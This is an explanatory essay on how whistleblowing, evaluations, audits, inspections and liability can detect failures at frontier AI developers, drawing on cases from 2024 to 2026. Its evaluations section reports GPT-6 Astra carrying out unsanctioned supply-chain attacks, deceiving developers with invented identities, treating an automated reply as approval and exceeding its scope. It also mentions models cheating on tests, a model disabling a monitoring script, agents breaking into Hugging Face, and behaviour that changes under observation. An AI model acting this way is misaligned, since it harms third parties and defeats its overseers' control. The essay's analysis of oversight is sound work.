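# Whistleblowing compared with audits, evaluations, inspections and liability in the oversight of AI developers

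## The failures oversight must find and the tools for finding them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Oversight of these companies means finding out from outside whether they handle the dangers of their models properly, and acting if they do not. Definitions of the frontier differ. California's SB 53, a 2025 law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier by performance and includes any system no more than a year behind the best. The two definitions probably cover much the same companies today, but that could change if developers find ways to train equally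 capable models with less computation.

Outsiders can use a released model, but the company's staff hold the records of how it was trained, which tests were run and who argued against the release. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 developers on what they make public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites average scores of 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigation and 15% for the effects of models after release. Those scores are two years old, and the one for risk mitigation may well be higher now, because SB 53 has since required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The companies still write those summaries themselves, however. Public material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, as Brundage and colleagues note, or enough information to tell whether the company softened or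 withheld a bad result. Developers that let outsiders see more usually do so under private contracts and have a large say over the timing, the scope and what the outsiders may publish.

Some models never reach the public, or reach it only after months of use inside the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that catastrophic risks could emerge in that period, when outsiders have nothing to test. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the only people able to recognise a model's risks will often be those who helped to build it. But a company can disclose only what it knows, and Bommasani and colleagues doubt that developers alone can fully understand a technology this new. How much a tool can find therefore depends on whether anyone already knows about the failure.

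### Four kinds of failure

Concealment means the company, or some people in it, know of a danger or breach and hide it from outsiders. Suppose a test shows a new model can break into hospital networks, and a vice-president deletes the result from the safety report before publication. Perhaps ten people know, and everything an investigator would want is already in someone's memory or email.

In a culture failure, habits and incentives lead staff to discount safety concerns, or to delay or stop raising them, even if nobody breaks a rule. For example, an engineer might notice that a model occasionally switches off a monitoring script, but mark the problem as low priority because two colleagues who delayed a launch over something similar last year missed their promotions. Knowledge of this kind of failure is split among several people. The engineer knows about the script, someone in personnel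 knows who was promoted, and possibly no one has connected the two. Members of close-knit groups also tend to censor their own doubts and explain away warnings. Psychologists call this groupthink, and Brundage and colleagues give it as a reason for bringing in outsiders.

It is also hard to judge a company's culture from documents. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned in October 2026 and called the company's culture broken; OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. Both statements could be true, because a company can stop a launch over a serious warning and still teach its staff to ignore lesser ones.

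Rushed testing means that the company shortens, skips or overrules safety tests to meet a release date. For example, a team might plan six weeks of tests, but managers allow only nine days after a rival announces a launch. The testers and managers would all know that testing was cut short, but not what the full tests would have found, if anything. An insider could therefore report that the company broke its plan, but not how dangerous the model is. The pressure to rush arises because the developer competes on speed while also judging whether its own system is too risky to release.

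A capability surprise occurs when a model can do something dangerous that nobody inside or outside the company had recognised. Suppose a model passes every test its developer can think of. After its release, a hobbyist connects it to cheap laboratory-planning software, and the two systems together can carry out dangerous chemistry that neither could manage alone. No employee could have warned of the danger, even with strong whistleblower protection, and the company's files contain no record of it, so it has to be discovered by experiment or by accident.

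Real cases will often mix these failures. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose routine safety test shows that its newest model can plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, then misdescribes the test results in public. The testing was adequate, but the company responded badly to the results and then was dishonest about them. A capability surprise can also turn into concealment within a day, because once somebody inside the company finds the capability, the company either deals with it or starts to hide it.

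### Five tools, and licensing

Whistleblowing, or insider disclosure, happens when someone who knows of danger or wrongdoing through work at or for a company reports it to management, an authority or the public. Whistleblower protection is the law that forbids retaliation for certain disclosures and gives the discloser a remedy. Some people blow the whistle without protection, and a protection can go unused for years.

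An evaluation is a test, run by the developer or an outside body, of what a model can do or tends to do. Brundage and colleagues also use the word for measurements of the company. An audit is an independent check of the company's practices and claims against a stated standard, usually by a firm the company hires. Auditors may read evaluation results, but their task is to check whether the company ran the tests it promised and described them honestly. A company that promised little could therefore pass the audit even if its model was dangerous.

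An inspection resembles an audit, but a public authority carries it out and has the legal power to demand access, records or answers. An auditor can only request them, and can withdraw or publish a complaint if the company refuses. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm caused, which courts enforce after the harm has happened. A fine for breaking a safety rule is not liability in this sense, because it can be imposed even if nobody was harmed.

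Licensing prohibits starting or continuing an activity without official permission. It puts the burden on the company to produce evidence before it acts, but adds no new way of seeing into the company. American pesticide regulation works roughly this way. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the Environmental Protection Agency assesses toxicity studies that cover human exposure and long-term ecological effects, and re-examines products later, with conditional registrations and emergency exemptions where farmers cannot wait. Some AI bills would license auditors rather than developers, which controls who may check a company but leaves the company free to launch.

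| | Who looks | At what | Before or after harm | Who chooses the moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider disclosure | Someone who works at or for the company | Mostly the company's conduct; sometimes the model | Either | The discloser |
| Evaluation | The developer's staff or outside testers | The model | Ideally before | The developer before release; after release, anyone with access |
| Audit | An independent firm, usually in the company's pay | Practices and claims | Usually before | The company and the auditor by contract, or a calendar set by law |
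| Inspection | A public authority | Conduct and records, and the model if the law allows | Either | The authority |
| Liability | Injured people, their lawyers and a court | Harm already done and the conduct behind it | After | The injured people, within legal time limits |
| Licensing | A permitting authority | The company's evidence for its application | Before | The company applies, then has to wait |

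A company that sets the date of an inspection can prepare for it. Food regulators sample at random along the supply chain, and European product-safety authorities spot-check goods and can order recalls; Brundage and colleagues draw on both as models for AI. By contrast, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the researchers' report. Because the researchers had no power to demand anything, their investigation was closer to an audit than an inspection, with the seven questions in place of a standard.

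Outside checkers also tend to lose independence as they gain access. Goyal and colleagues place them on a spectrum from a small group of embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer and see a great deal, to a large body of independent auditors, who see less. An embedded evaluator may know nearly as much as an employee, in which case deciding what that person may tell the public is much like deciding what a whistleblower may disclose.

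### Detecting, deterring and stopping

An oversight tool can reveal a failure, deter it, or stop it. People debating AI oversight often confuse these functions, usually by assuming that revealing a danger will end it.

Whistleblower protection can deter misconduct even if it never exposes any. If staff believe that the law will protect them when they tell a government agency about a misleading statement or a dangerous practice, managers have more reason to avoid both. Brundage and colleagues count this as a main benefit of whistleblower protection. A hotline that nobody calls may therefore mean either that the company behaves well or that its staff are afraid to use it.

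But deterrence only works on choices. Managers choose to hide a result or cut a test, and the prospect of exposure or damages can change their minds. A capability surprise is not a choice, so that prospect can at most push the company to look harder before release. Culture failure is a mixed case, because executives choose the bonuses and deadlines but may not see how these affect the people below them.

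The power to stop a developer is scarcer than either. Neither a disclosure nor an audit report stops anything until someone with authority acts on it. That may be the company's own management or board, a regulator that can order a halt, a court, or a licensing body that can withhold permission. In the nine-day test, a tester might send California's Attorney General a full account on the Monday before a Thursday launch. If the company broke its own published safety framework, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but nothing in SB 53 provides for holding back the launch, so the model still goes out.

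Legislators can also create a power to stop AI developers that is very hard to use. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, objects on these grounds to a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic has been circulating. *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, by Wiblin, says the bill would let the federal government halt a training run only if the Commerce Secretary personally took a detailed case to one court in Washington, and each order would lapse after 45 days. An agency could have excellent information and still lose in court. Conversely, a board of directors can halt any release but acts on the information that reaches it, which may be very little in a company with a bad safety culture.

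### Two borderline cases

Suppose an employee of an outside evaluator reports that the developer cut a test short, allowing nine days instead of the planned six weeks. The test is an evaluation, but her report is an insider disclosure, because she knows of the problem through work done for the developer and it concerns the developer's conduct. The evaluation alone might have hidden the problem, since "no dangerous capability found" can be true of nine days' work. If her firm had stated in its published findings that the test was cut short, the same fact would have come out through the evaluation and would not count as whistleblowing.

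An outside evaluator's employee who reports a problem may have no protection, whatever label she is given. Bommasani and colleagues leave open whether whistleblower protections should cover contractors, because coverage widens accountability but requires developers to build more reporting channels. SB 53 defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and does not mention the staff of outside evaluators. Its ban on retaliation applies to the frontier developer, but her employer is the evaluator, which could dismiss her and may want the developer's next contract.

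The other hard case is the safety researcher whose job is to report problems. Read literally, the definition of insider disclosure would cover every memo he writes to management about a danger he knows of through his work, which would make the term useless. A workable line is to treat a test result sent up the usual chain as part of the evaluation, and to call it a disclosure when he reports that the company is ignoring, hiding or misrepresenting the result. His job does help him get legal protection under SB 53, which singles out the people responsible for assessing these risks. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which, as Bullock and Arnold point out, protects only reports that someone has broken the law.

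Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One was Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". OpenAI said that all three had violated policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right.

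The dispute does show how much authorisation matters. The same conversation with METR could be assigned work on an outside investigation, a disclosure of danger, or a leak of company secrets, depending on what the researcher said and what his managers had approved. If it was a disclosure, SB 53 would not protect it, because the law covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, and METR is none of these.

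## Insider disclosure: what employees can reveal and what they cannot

An insider disclosure changes something only if someone at the company witnesses a failure, recognises it as a failure and reports it, and whoever receives the report then acts. The chance that all four steps happen is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. The figures in this table are purely illustrative.

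| Step | Chance, given the steps before it | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone witnesses the failure | 0.9 | More people with access to tests, logs and decisions |
| That person recognises it as a failure | 0.7 | Training, and written safety commitments to compare with |
| That person reports it | 0.2 | Protection against retaliation, anonymous channels |
| The recipient acts | 0.5 | Technical staff, legal powers |

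The product is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.063, or about one failure in sixteen. Protection against retaliation mainly improves the chance that a witness reports. If a good law doubled that chance to 0.4, the product would rise to 0.126. If every witness reported, it would still be only 0.315, because protection doesn't help people notice the problem or make a regulator competent. If the recipient acts on only one report in twenty, the product is 0.0063, and doubling the rate of reporting raises it to just 0.0126.

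The steps also influence each other. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) is a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. It calls the expectation that nobody will act the primary deterrent to whistleblowing. The guide gives no figures, but the claim seems plausible, since few people would risk their job to make a report they expect to be ignored. If so, a recipient who is more likely to act also makes witnesses more willing to report. Suppose the chance of action rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance that a witness who notices a problem reports it rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The total is then about 0.15, more than double the original, with no change to the law on retaliation.

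### How many people know

The chance of a report depends heavily on the number of witnesses. If each witness has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one of *n* witnesses reports is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64 per cent for twenty witnesses and 14 per cent for three. A company with something to hide can therefore make a report much less likely by keeping the group small. It can usually do this without looking suspicious, because restricting access to files also protects its secrets from theft.

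But witnesses' decisions to report are probably not independent, especially in a company with a bad safety culture, where they may share a manager and may all have watched the same colleague lose a promotion for speaking up. Suppose that in one company out of ten the culture is open and each witness independently has an even chance of reporting, while in the other nine nobody ever reports anything. The average witness still reports with probability 0.05, but increasing the number of witnesses from three to twenty only raises the chance of a report at a randomly chosen company from about 9 to 10 per cent. Some witnesses may also keep quiet because they assume that someone else will report.

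At the aircraft maker Boeing, for example, whistleblowers had each seen safety hazards but did not know of one another, so none could give a full account of the company's negligence, according to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025). After one of them, Joshua Dean, died, ten more employees came forward. The ten had presumably known about the hazards for some time, so a regulator who took their earlier silence as reassurance would have been wrong.

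### What insiders see of each failure

Insider disclosure works best against concealment. The people who hide a test result know what they hid and why it mattered, so the chances of witnessing and recognising the failure are both close to one. In the earlier example, ten people knew about the deleted hospital-network result. If each had a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 40 per cent. An insider can also tell an investigator which email to ask for, which may be more useful than the insider's testimony. The main weakness is that the people who know the most probably helped hide the result, so they would also be reporting themselves.

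Far more people witness a culture failure, but they are worse at recognising it. Someone who has spent three years in a company where warnings lead to no action may think this is normal. People who are leaving are often more willing to describe the problem. Jan Leike, an OpenAI executive, resigned in May 2024, days after the company launched its model GPT-4o, and wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat", the Sun Journal reports. His statement is informative because of his position, but it is a judgement that a regulator could not check against a document. Similar judgements given separately by people on several teams would be much stronger evidence.

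Rushed testing is easier to establish because an investigator can check the planned and actual length of the tests against calendars and logs in an afternoon.

Employees cannot disclose a dangerous capability that nobody at the company has discovered, but they can still help in limited ways. They use new models before the public does and may be the first to notice something odd. They also know which tests nobody has run. An employee could report that the company never checked a model for chemical-weapons skills without knowing what the check would find.

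### Fewer witnesses as AI does more of the research

Fewer people may see any given piece of work as AI systems take over research. Anthropic published figures on this shift in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading here means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated in more than 90% of the work, and was not fully autonomous in any of the areas that Anthropic measured.

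About 30,000 AI agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system reads transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, to people. Engineers also have much more output to keep track of. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025.

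If work that once took twenty people now takes three people and a few hundred agents, the chance of a report falls from 64 per cent to about 14 per cent by the earlier arithmetic. The effect depends on the kind of failure. Executives, lawyers and communications staff still decide what to release and publish, so concealing a test result probably needs about as many people as before. The loss is likely to be greater for engineering failures, for example when an agent skips a safety check that keeps failing and nobody reads the log.

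AI agents leave transcripts, which are a fuller record than human memory, so an employee who knew where to look could give a regulator better evidence in 2026 than in 2023. But someone has to look at the transcripts, and the developer decides who receives alerts from its monitors.

Outsiders could make up some of the shortfall. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, but they may not be free to publish everything they learn. METR had a high level of access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The public therefore has to take much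 on trust, including how quickly people's role in AI R&D is shrinking.

### Three episodes at OpenAI

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or else lose equity they had already earned. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the ban covered even criticism based on publicly known facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI quickly apologised, promised not to enforce the terms and said it would drop them from future contracts.

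That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and to whistleblower laws that cover only illegal conduct when "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". In July, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. They alleged that the company made staff waive the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers and get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Wilson and colleagues described the complaint as still unresolved in June 2025.

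OpenAI backed down, but the law that had let it write such terms did not change. Bullock and Arnold pointed out in 2025 that another developer could propose similar ones. A court might refuse to enforce them, but the threat of a lawsuit could still keep people quiet. SB 53 has since restricted such terms in California, while the federal bill on AI whistleblowers was still before Congress in August 2026.

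In the second case, the *Washington Post* reported in the summer of 2024, citing insiders, that OpenAI had shortened its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. According to the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into a single week although employees complained. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* cites three sources who described pressure on the safety team, one of whom said "We basically failed at the process". The company had sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began.

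The many articles about GPT-4o's safety testing all rely on one newspaper's reporting, so their number doesn't make the account more reliable. The claim that the launch date compressed the testing is still fairly secure, because a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, agreed with it. The representative added that the team was rethinking its whole approach, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. Windows Central reports that an OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged the launch had been stressful. None of this shows that GPT-4o was dangerous in the ways the tests were meant to catch, and staff had expected it to pass. OpenAI has since faced lawsuits over GPT-4o.

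In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee on grounds of sex, which she denies. TechSpot reports that OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The dispute was still unresolved in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff would draw their own conclusions. They are probably right about the staff, but people who object to a product can also commit misconduct, and outsiders cannot tell whether this dismissal was for misconduct or in retaliation. The dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 led to the same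 impasse.

When an employee claims she was dismissed for a disclosure, Ganz and Koch would require her to show only that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. They would also presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected disclosure. This would help many genuine whistleblowers, but it would make it harder for a company to dismiss an employee over a serious complaint if the employee had filed a disclosure the week before.

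### What a disclosure costs

The most visible cost to an employee who discloses is money. Ganz and Koch put the median total pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57% (about $245,000 to $317,000) is equity. These figures are self-reported and only a rough guide. Engineers who lose their jobs normally lose any unvested equity. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let a wronged employee recover it, but existing statutes do not explicitly say so. An employee deciding whether to speak therefore has to weigh a certain loss this year against a likely award several years later.

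High pay could also make disclosure easier, because an employee who has saved several years of it can live without a salary for longer than a power plant technician could. But equity gives every employee a stake in the company's value, which a serious disclosure could reduce. Laws against retaliation don't prevent this loss, because the employer doesn't impose it.

Many employees of American AI companies are not US citizens. If the company dismisses them, they can lose their visas and may have to leave the country before a court hears their case. Ganz and Koch propose granting them temporary lawful presence if there is reasonable cause to believe that the conduct they disclosed took place. Without a measure like this, an engineer on a visa risks much more by reporting a failure than a citizen with the same formal legal protection.

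Damage to a career is harder to measure and prove. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee said to expect "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A whistleblower who gets duller projects and a lukewarm reference has little evidence to take to court. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a reputation as a troublemaker could shut a whistleblower out of much of the field.

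Legal remedies can take years even in an industry with its own whistleblower law. John Barnett, a Boeing employee, brought a retaliation claim under the procedure for aviation workers. The government's investigation took almost four years, and another three passed before he gave his deposition. He died by suicide before the deposition was finished. Wilson and colleagues propose letting AI whistleblowers take a claim to a federal court if the Department of Labor has not decided it within 180 days.

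Disclosures can also harm other people. LawAI points out that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's methods by hiring one of its engineers. Publicly disclosing a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. Wilson and colleagues reply that there are few known cases of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets, that an employee can often report a test result without describing the technique behind it, and that confidential reports to officials keep the information from competitors.

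The reply is convincing for most commercial secrets but less so for dangerous capabilities, because the best evidence that a model can help to build a weapon may be the prompts that make it do so. The recipient of a report would need those prompts to verify it, and would then have to store them safely.

Insiders also make honest mistakes. A tester might report an alarming score that came from a badly configured test. Wilson and colleagues accept such errors in exchange for catching real catastrophes, and the usual legal standard requires only that the employee reasonably believed the report. But the burden of false alarms depends on the recipient's size. If a government office has five technical staff and each false alarm takes one of them ten working days to resolve, fifty false alarms a year would use up nearly half of the staff's time.

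### Dangers that are legal

The most important gap in California's general whistleblower statute is that it covers only reports of lawbreaking. LawAI gives the example of a company whose internal tests show that a model provides extremely effective help with making a biological weapon once a user gets around its safeguards. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests tells a government agency. If no law forbids the release, she hasn't reported a violation, and the company may be free to dismiss her.

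The gap is wide in AI because legislators have prohibited so little. Courts can also take years to decide how old laws apply to new technology, and an AI employee needs to know sooner than that whether her report is protected. Bullock and Arnold draw a comparison with Napster, a file-sharing service that started in 1999, when nobody was sure whether it was legal. Similar services followed, and the Supreme Court did not settle the matter until 2005.

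Forty-four American states limit dismissals that offend public policy, but Wilson and colleagues note that courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statute that the employer broke. Under securities law, an employee can also report a company for fraud if it falsely tells investors that it follows certain safety practices. But if the company made no such claims, its staff would have no fraud to report, however dangerous its models were. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials also applies only to suspected violations of law. A person who reports a danger that breaks no law could therefore face both dismissal and a trade-secrets suit.

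Some existing laws protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone broke a law. Federal law does this for federal employees, and Illinois law does it for workers in general. SB 53 sets a narrower threshold of catastrophic harm, while the pending federal bill would adopt the broader wording for AI workers.

The broader standard covers only specific dangers, so Bullock and Arnold expect that it would not cover fears about highly speculative future harms. That would exclude much of what worries AI researchers. An employee with a test result would probably qualify, but one who thinks that the company's model three releases from now will escape human control probably would not, even if the prediction is right.

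It may also exclude most of what an employee could report about a failing workplace culture. For example, an engineer who reports that her colleagues have stopped raising concerns is describing something that makes many dangers more likely, but she cannot point to a specific one.

### Whether anyone can act on the report

Critics can object that these protections are useless if no competent body receives the disclosures. An attorney general's office with no machine-learning staff may be unable to tell a serious test result from a trivial one, and an agency that understands the result may lack the power to act on it. Supporters of whistleblower laws largely agree. Ganz and Koch consider an agency with the power to act as important as the protections themselves. They want it to have technical experts and deadlines for replying, and they cite European rules that require an acknowledgement within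 seven days and substantive feedback within three months. LawAI favours a designated office or hotline, which would also ease companies' fears about leaks.

One reply to the objection is Bullock and Arnold's argument that insiders are worth protecting because evaluations, audits and reporting duties were mostly not mandatory in the United States when they wrote in 2025. Protection costs companies almost nothing in the meantime, and legislators could learn from the disclosures what powers an agency needs. Many reports also go to managers inside the company, who understand the technology and can act the same day. A law that protects internal reports can do some good before any agency is ready, provided the managers are not themselves the problem.

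Insiders can also go to the press, though this is risky. Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting public disclosures in American law, because they consider such protection unprecedented there. Insiders still go public, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a social-media post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says his departure drove public anxiety about the risks. Industry leaders called for a slowdown in the following days, but it is hard to say how much he contributed to those calls, because they may also have been prompted by OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face two months earlier.

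Publicity did get OpenAI to change its exit agreements within weeks, but that was easy to fix because the company only had to delete a few clauses from a contract. Delaying a model costs far more. The reports about GPT-4o's testing came out when the model was already in public use, so a regulator reading them could at most have asked for better tests next time.

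## Evaluations: measuring what a model can do

An evaluator sets the model a task and records what it does, so an evaluation can find, before anyone is hurt, a dangerous capability that nobody at the company had recognised. Evaluation is the main tool for finding such capabilities, because employees do not know about them to report them and the company's files contain no record of them for auditors to find.

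In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a few days of its own tests on Astra, an unreleased model, had shown large advances in coding and cybersecurity. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. In further tests, Astra wrote an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file, and OpenAI concluded that the model met the critical threshold.

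OpenAI was already testing for cyber skills, however, so it was surprised only by how strong they were. Evaluators are much less likely to find a kind of danger they never thought to look for.

### How an outside evaluation runs

The developer and the evaluator first agree on which version of the model the evaluator gets, for how long, with which safeguards switched on, and what the evaluator may publish. Many of these agreements are voluntary, but the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets some expectations for its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), signatories should engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model and give them adequate access, documentation, computing power and staff. The code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. Access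 may include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards.

The word "may" allows developers to offer less. They also don't have to bring in outside testers for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. That judgement comes before the outside test that could refute it, so a model with an unsuspected capability might qualify for the exemption.

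The evaluator then chooses tasks to stand in for a danger too risky to test directly. For hacking, some tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Unlike a puzzle about a single weakness, a range tests whether the model can chain many steps together.

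The evaluator then tries to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. The model gets tools, software for running commands and keeping notes (called scaffolding), several attempts, and a large budget of tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Evaluators often ask for the safeguards to be turned off, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model is able to do the task. The budget matters a great deal. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computation changed how capable models appeared to be and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving.

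To score a model, evaluators have to read transcripts as well as count successes, because the model can reach the right answer in a way they didn't intend, such as by finding the answer key. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Finally, the evaluators write a report, which may go to the developer, a regulator or the public, depending on the access agreement.

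Unless the developer grants more access, an evaluator sees only the model it was given. It doesn't see discussions about whether to release the model, earlier results the developer threw away, or other checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different points in training). An evaluator could test one checkpoint thoroughly and report on it honestly while the developer released a more capable one.

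### The 32-step network

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, on a cyber range called The Last Ones. The task is to attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of its 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. No model had finished before. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

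A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The April version had never completed Cooling Tower. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also rolled out the newer checkpoint to its partners, so anyone who relied on the April result would have underestimated the model those partners were using.

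The rise from three successes to six is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the two checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the newer one would still get six or more about 18 per cent of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely.

AISI concluded from the April result that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks without human help, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The range had no defenders trying to stop the attack and little of the defensive software that real networks often have. The model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, and AISI had given it access to the network and told it to attack.

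### Attacks that nobody asked for

Evaluations can also measure what a model tends to do. In September 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, a test of whether GPT-6 Astra, the released version of OpenAI's Astra, would attack targets outside the limits of its assignment. The model was asked only to complete a cyber evaluation. In several earlier incidents, AI agents had gone beyond their assignments and attacked real organisations during security tests. To avoid that risk, AISI used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the entire scenario.

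GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack, which means compromising software that the target depends on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). During its attacks, GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

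Unclear instructions may explain some of this, but not all of it. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

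The institute had also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this sort of activity, so 29.2 per cent is not an estimate of how often the public version would succeed. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers this the main limitation of its results. It could bias them in either direction, since a model that suspects a simulation might behave better because someone is watching or worse because nothing real is at stake.

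AISI drew on earlier incidents to design the test and says that finding failures no previous model has shown remains an open problem. A developer might therefore pass every test based on past accidents and still cause a new kind of accident.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model attacks in 6.3 per cent of runs, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, ten independent runs would show no attack about half the time. An evaluator would need about 46 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. For behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, the same chance would require about 3,000 runs, yet a model with millions of users would produce it many times a day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

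### Why a score is a lower bound

An evaluation score is a lower bound on what a model can do. Completing a task without cheating shows that the model can do it, at least under the conditions of the test, but a model that fails might have succeeded with more tokens, better tools or a clearer prompt. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to go further with a larger budget. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence agency might be willing to pay for the extra tokens.

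Failures can also mislead people about which skill a model lacks. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, so its failure was very little evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

The lower bound applies only to the tested task, though, and the real task may be harder. A model that can take over a test network with no defenders might be caught within minutes on a bank's network. Evaluators can therefore underestimate a model's ability by failing to draw out its best performance, and overestimate the danger by using a test network that is too easy. Both errors can affect the same result, and there is no simple way to work out which is larger.

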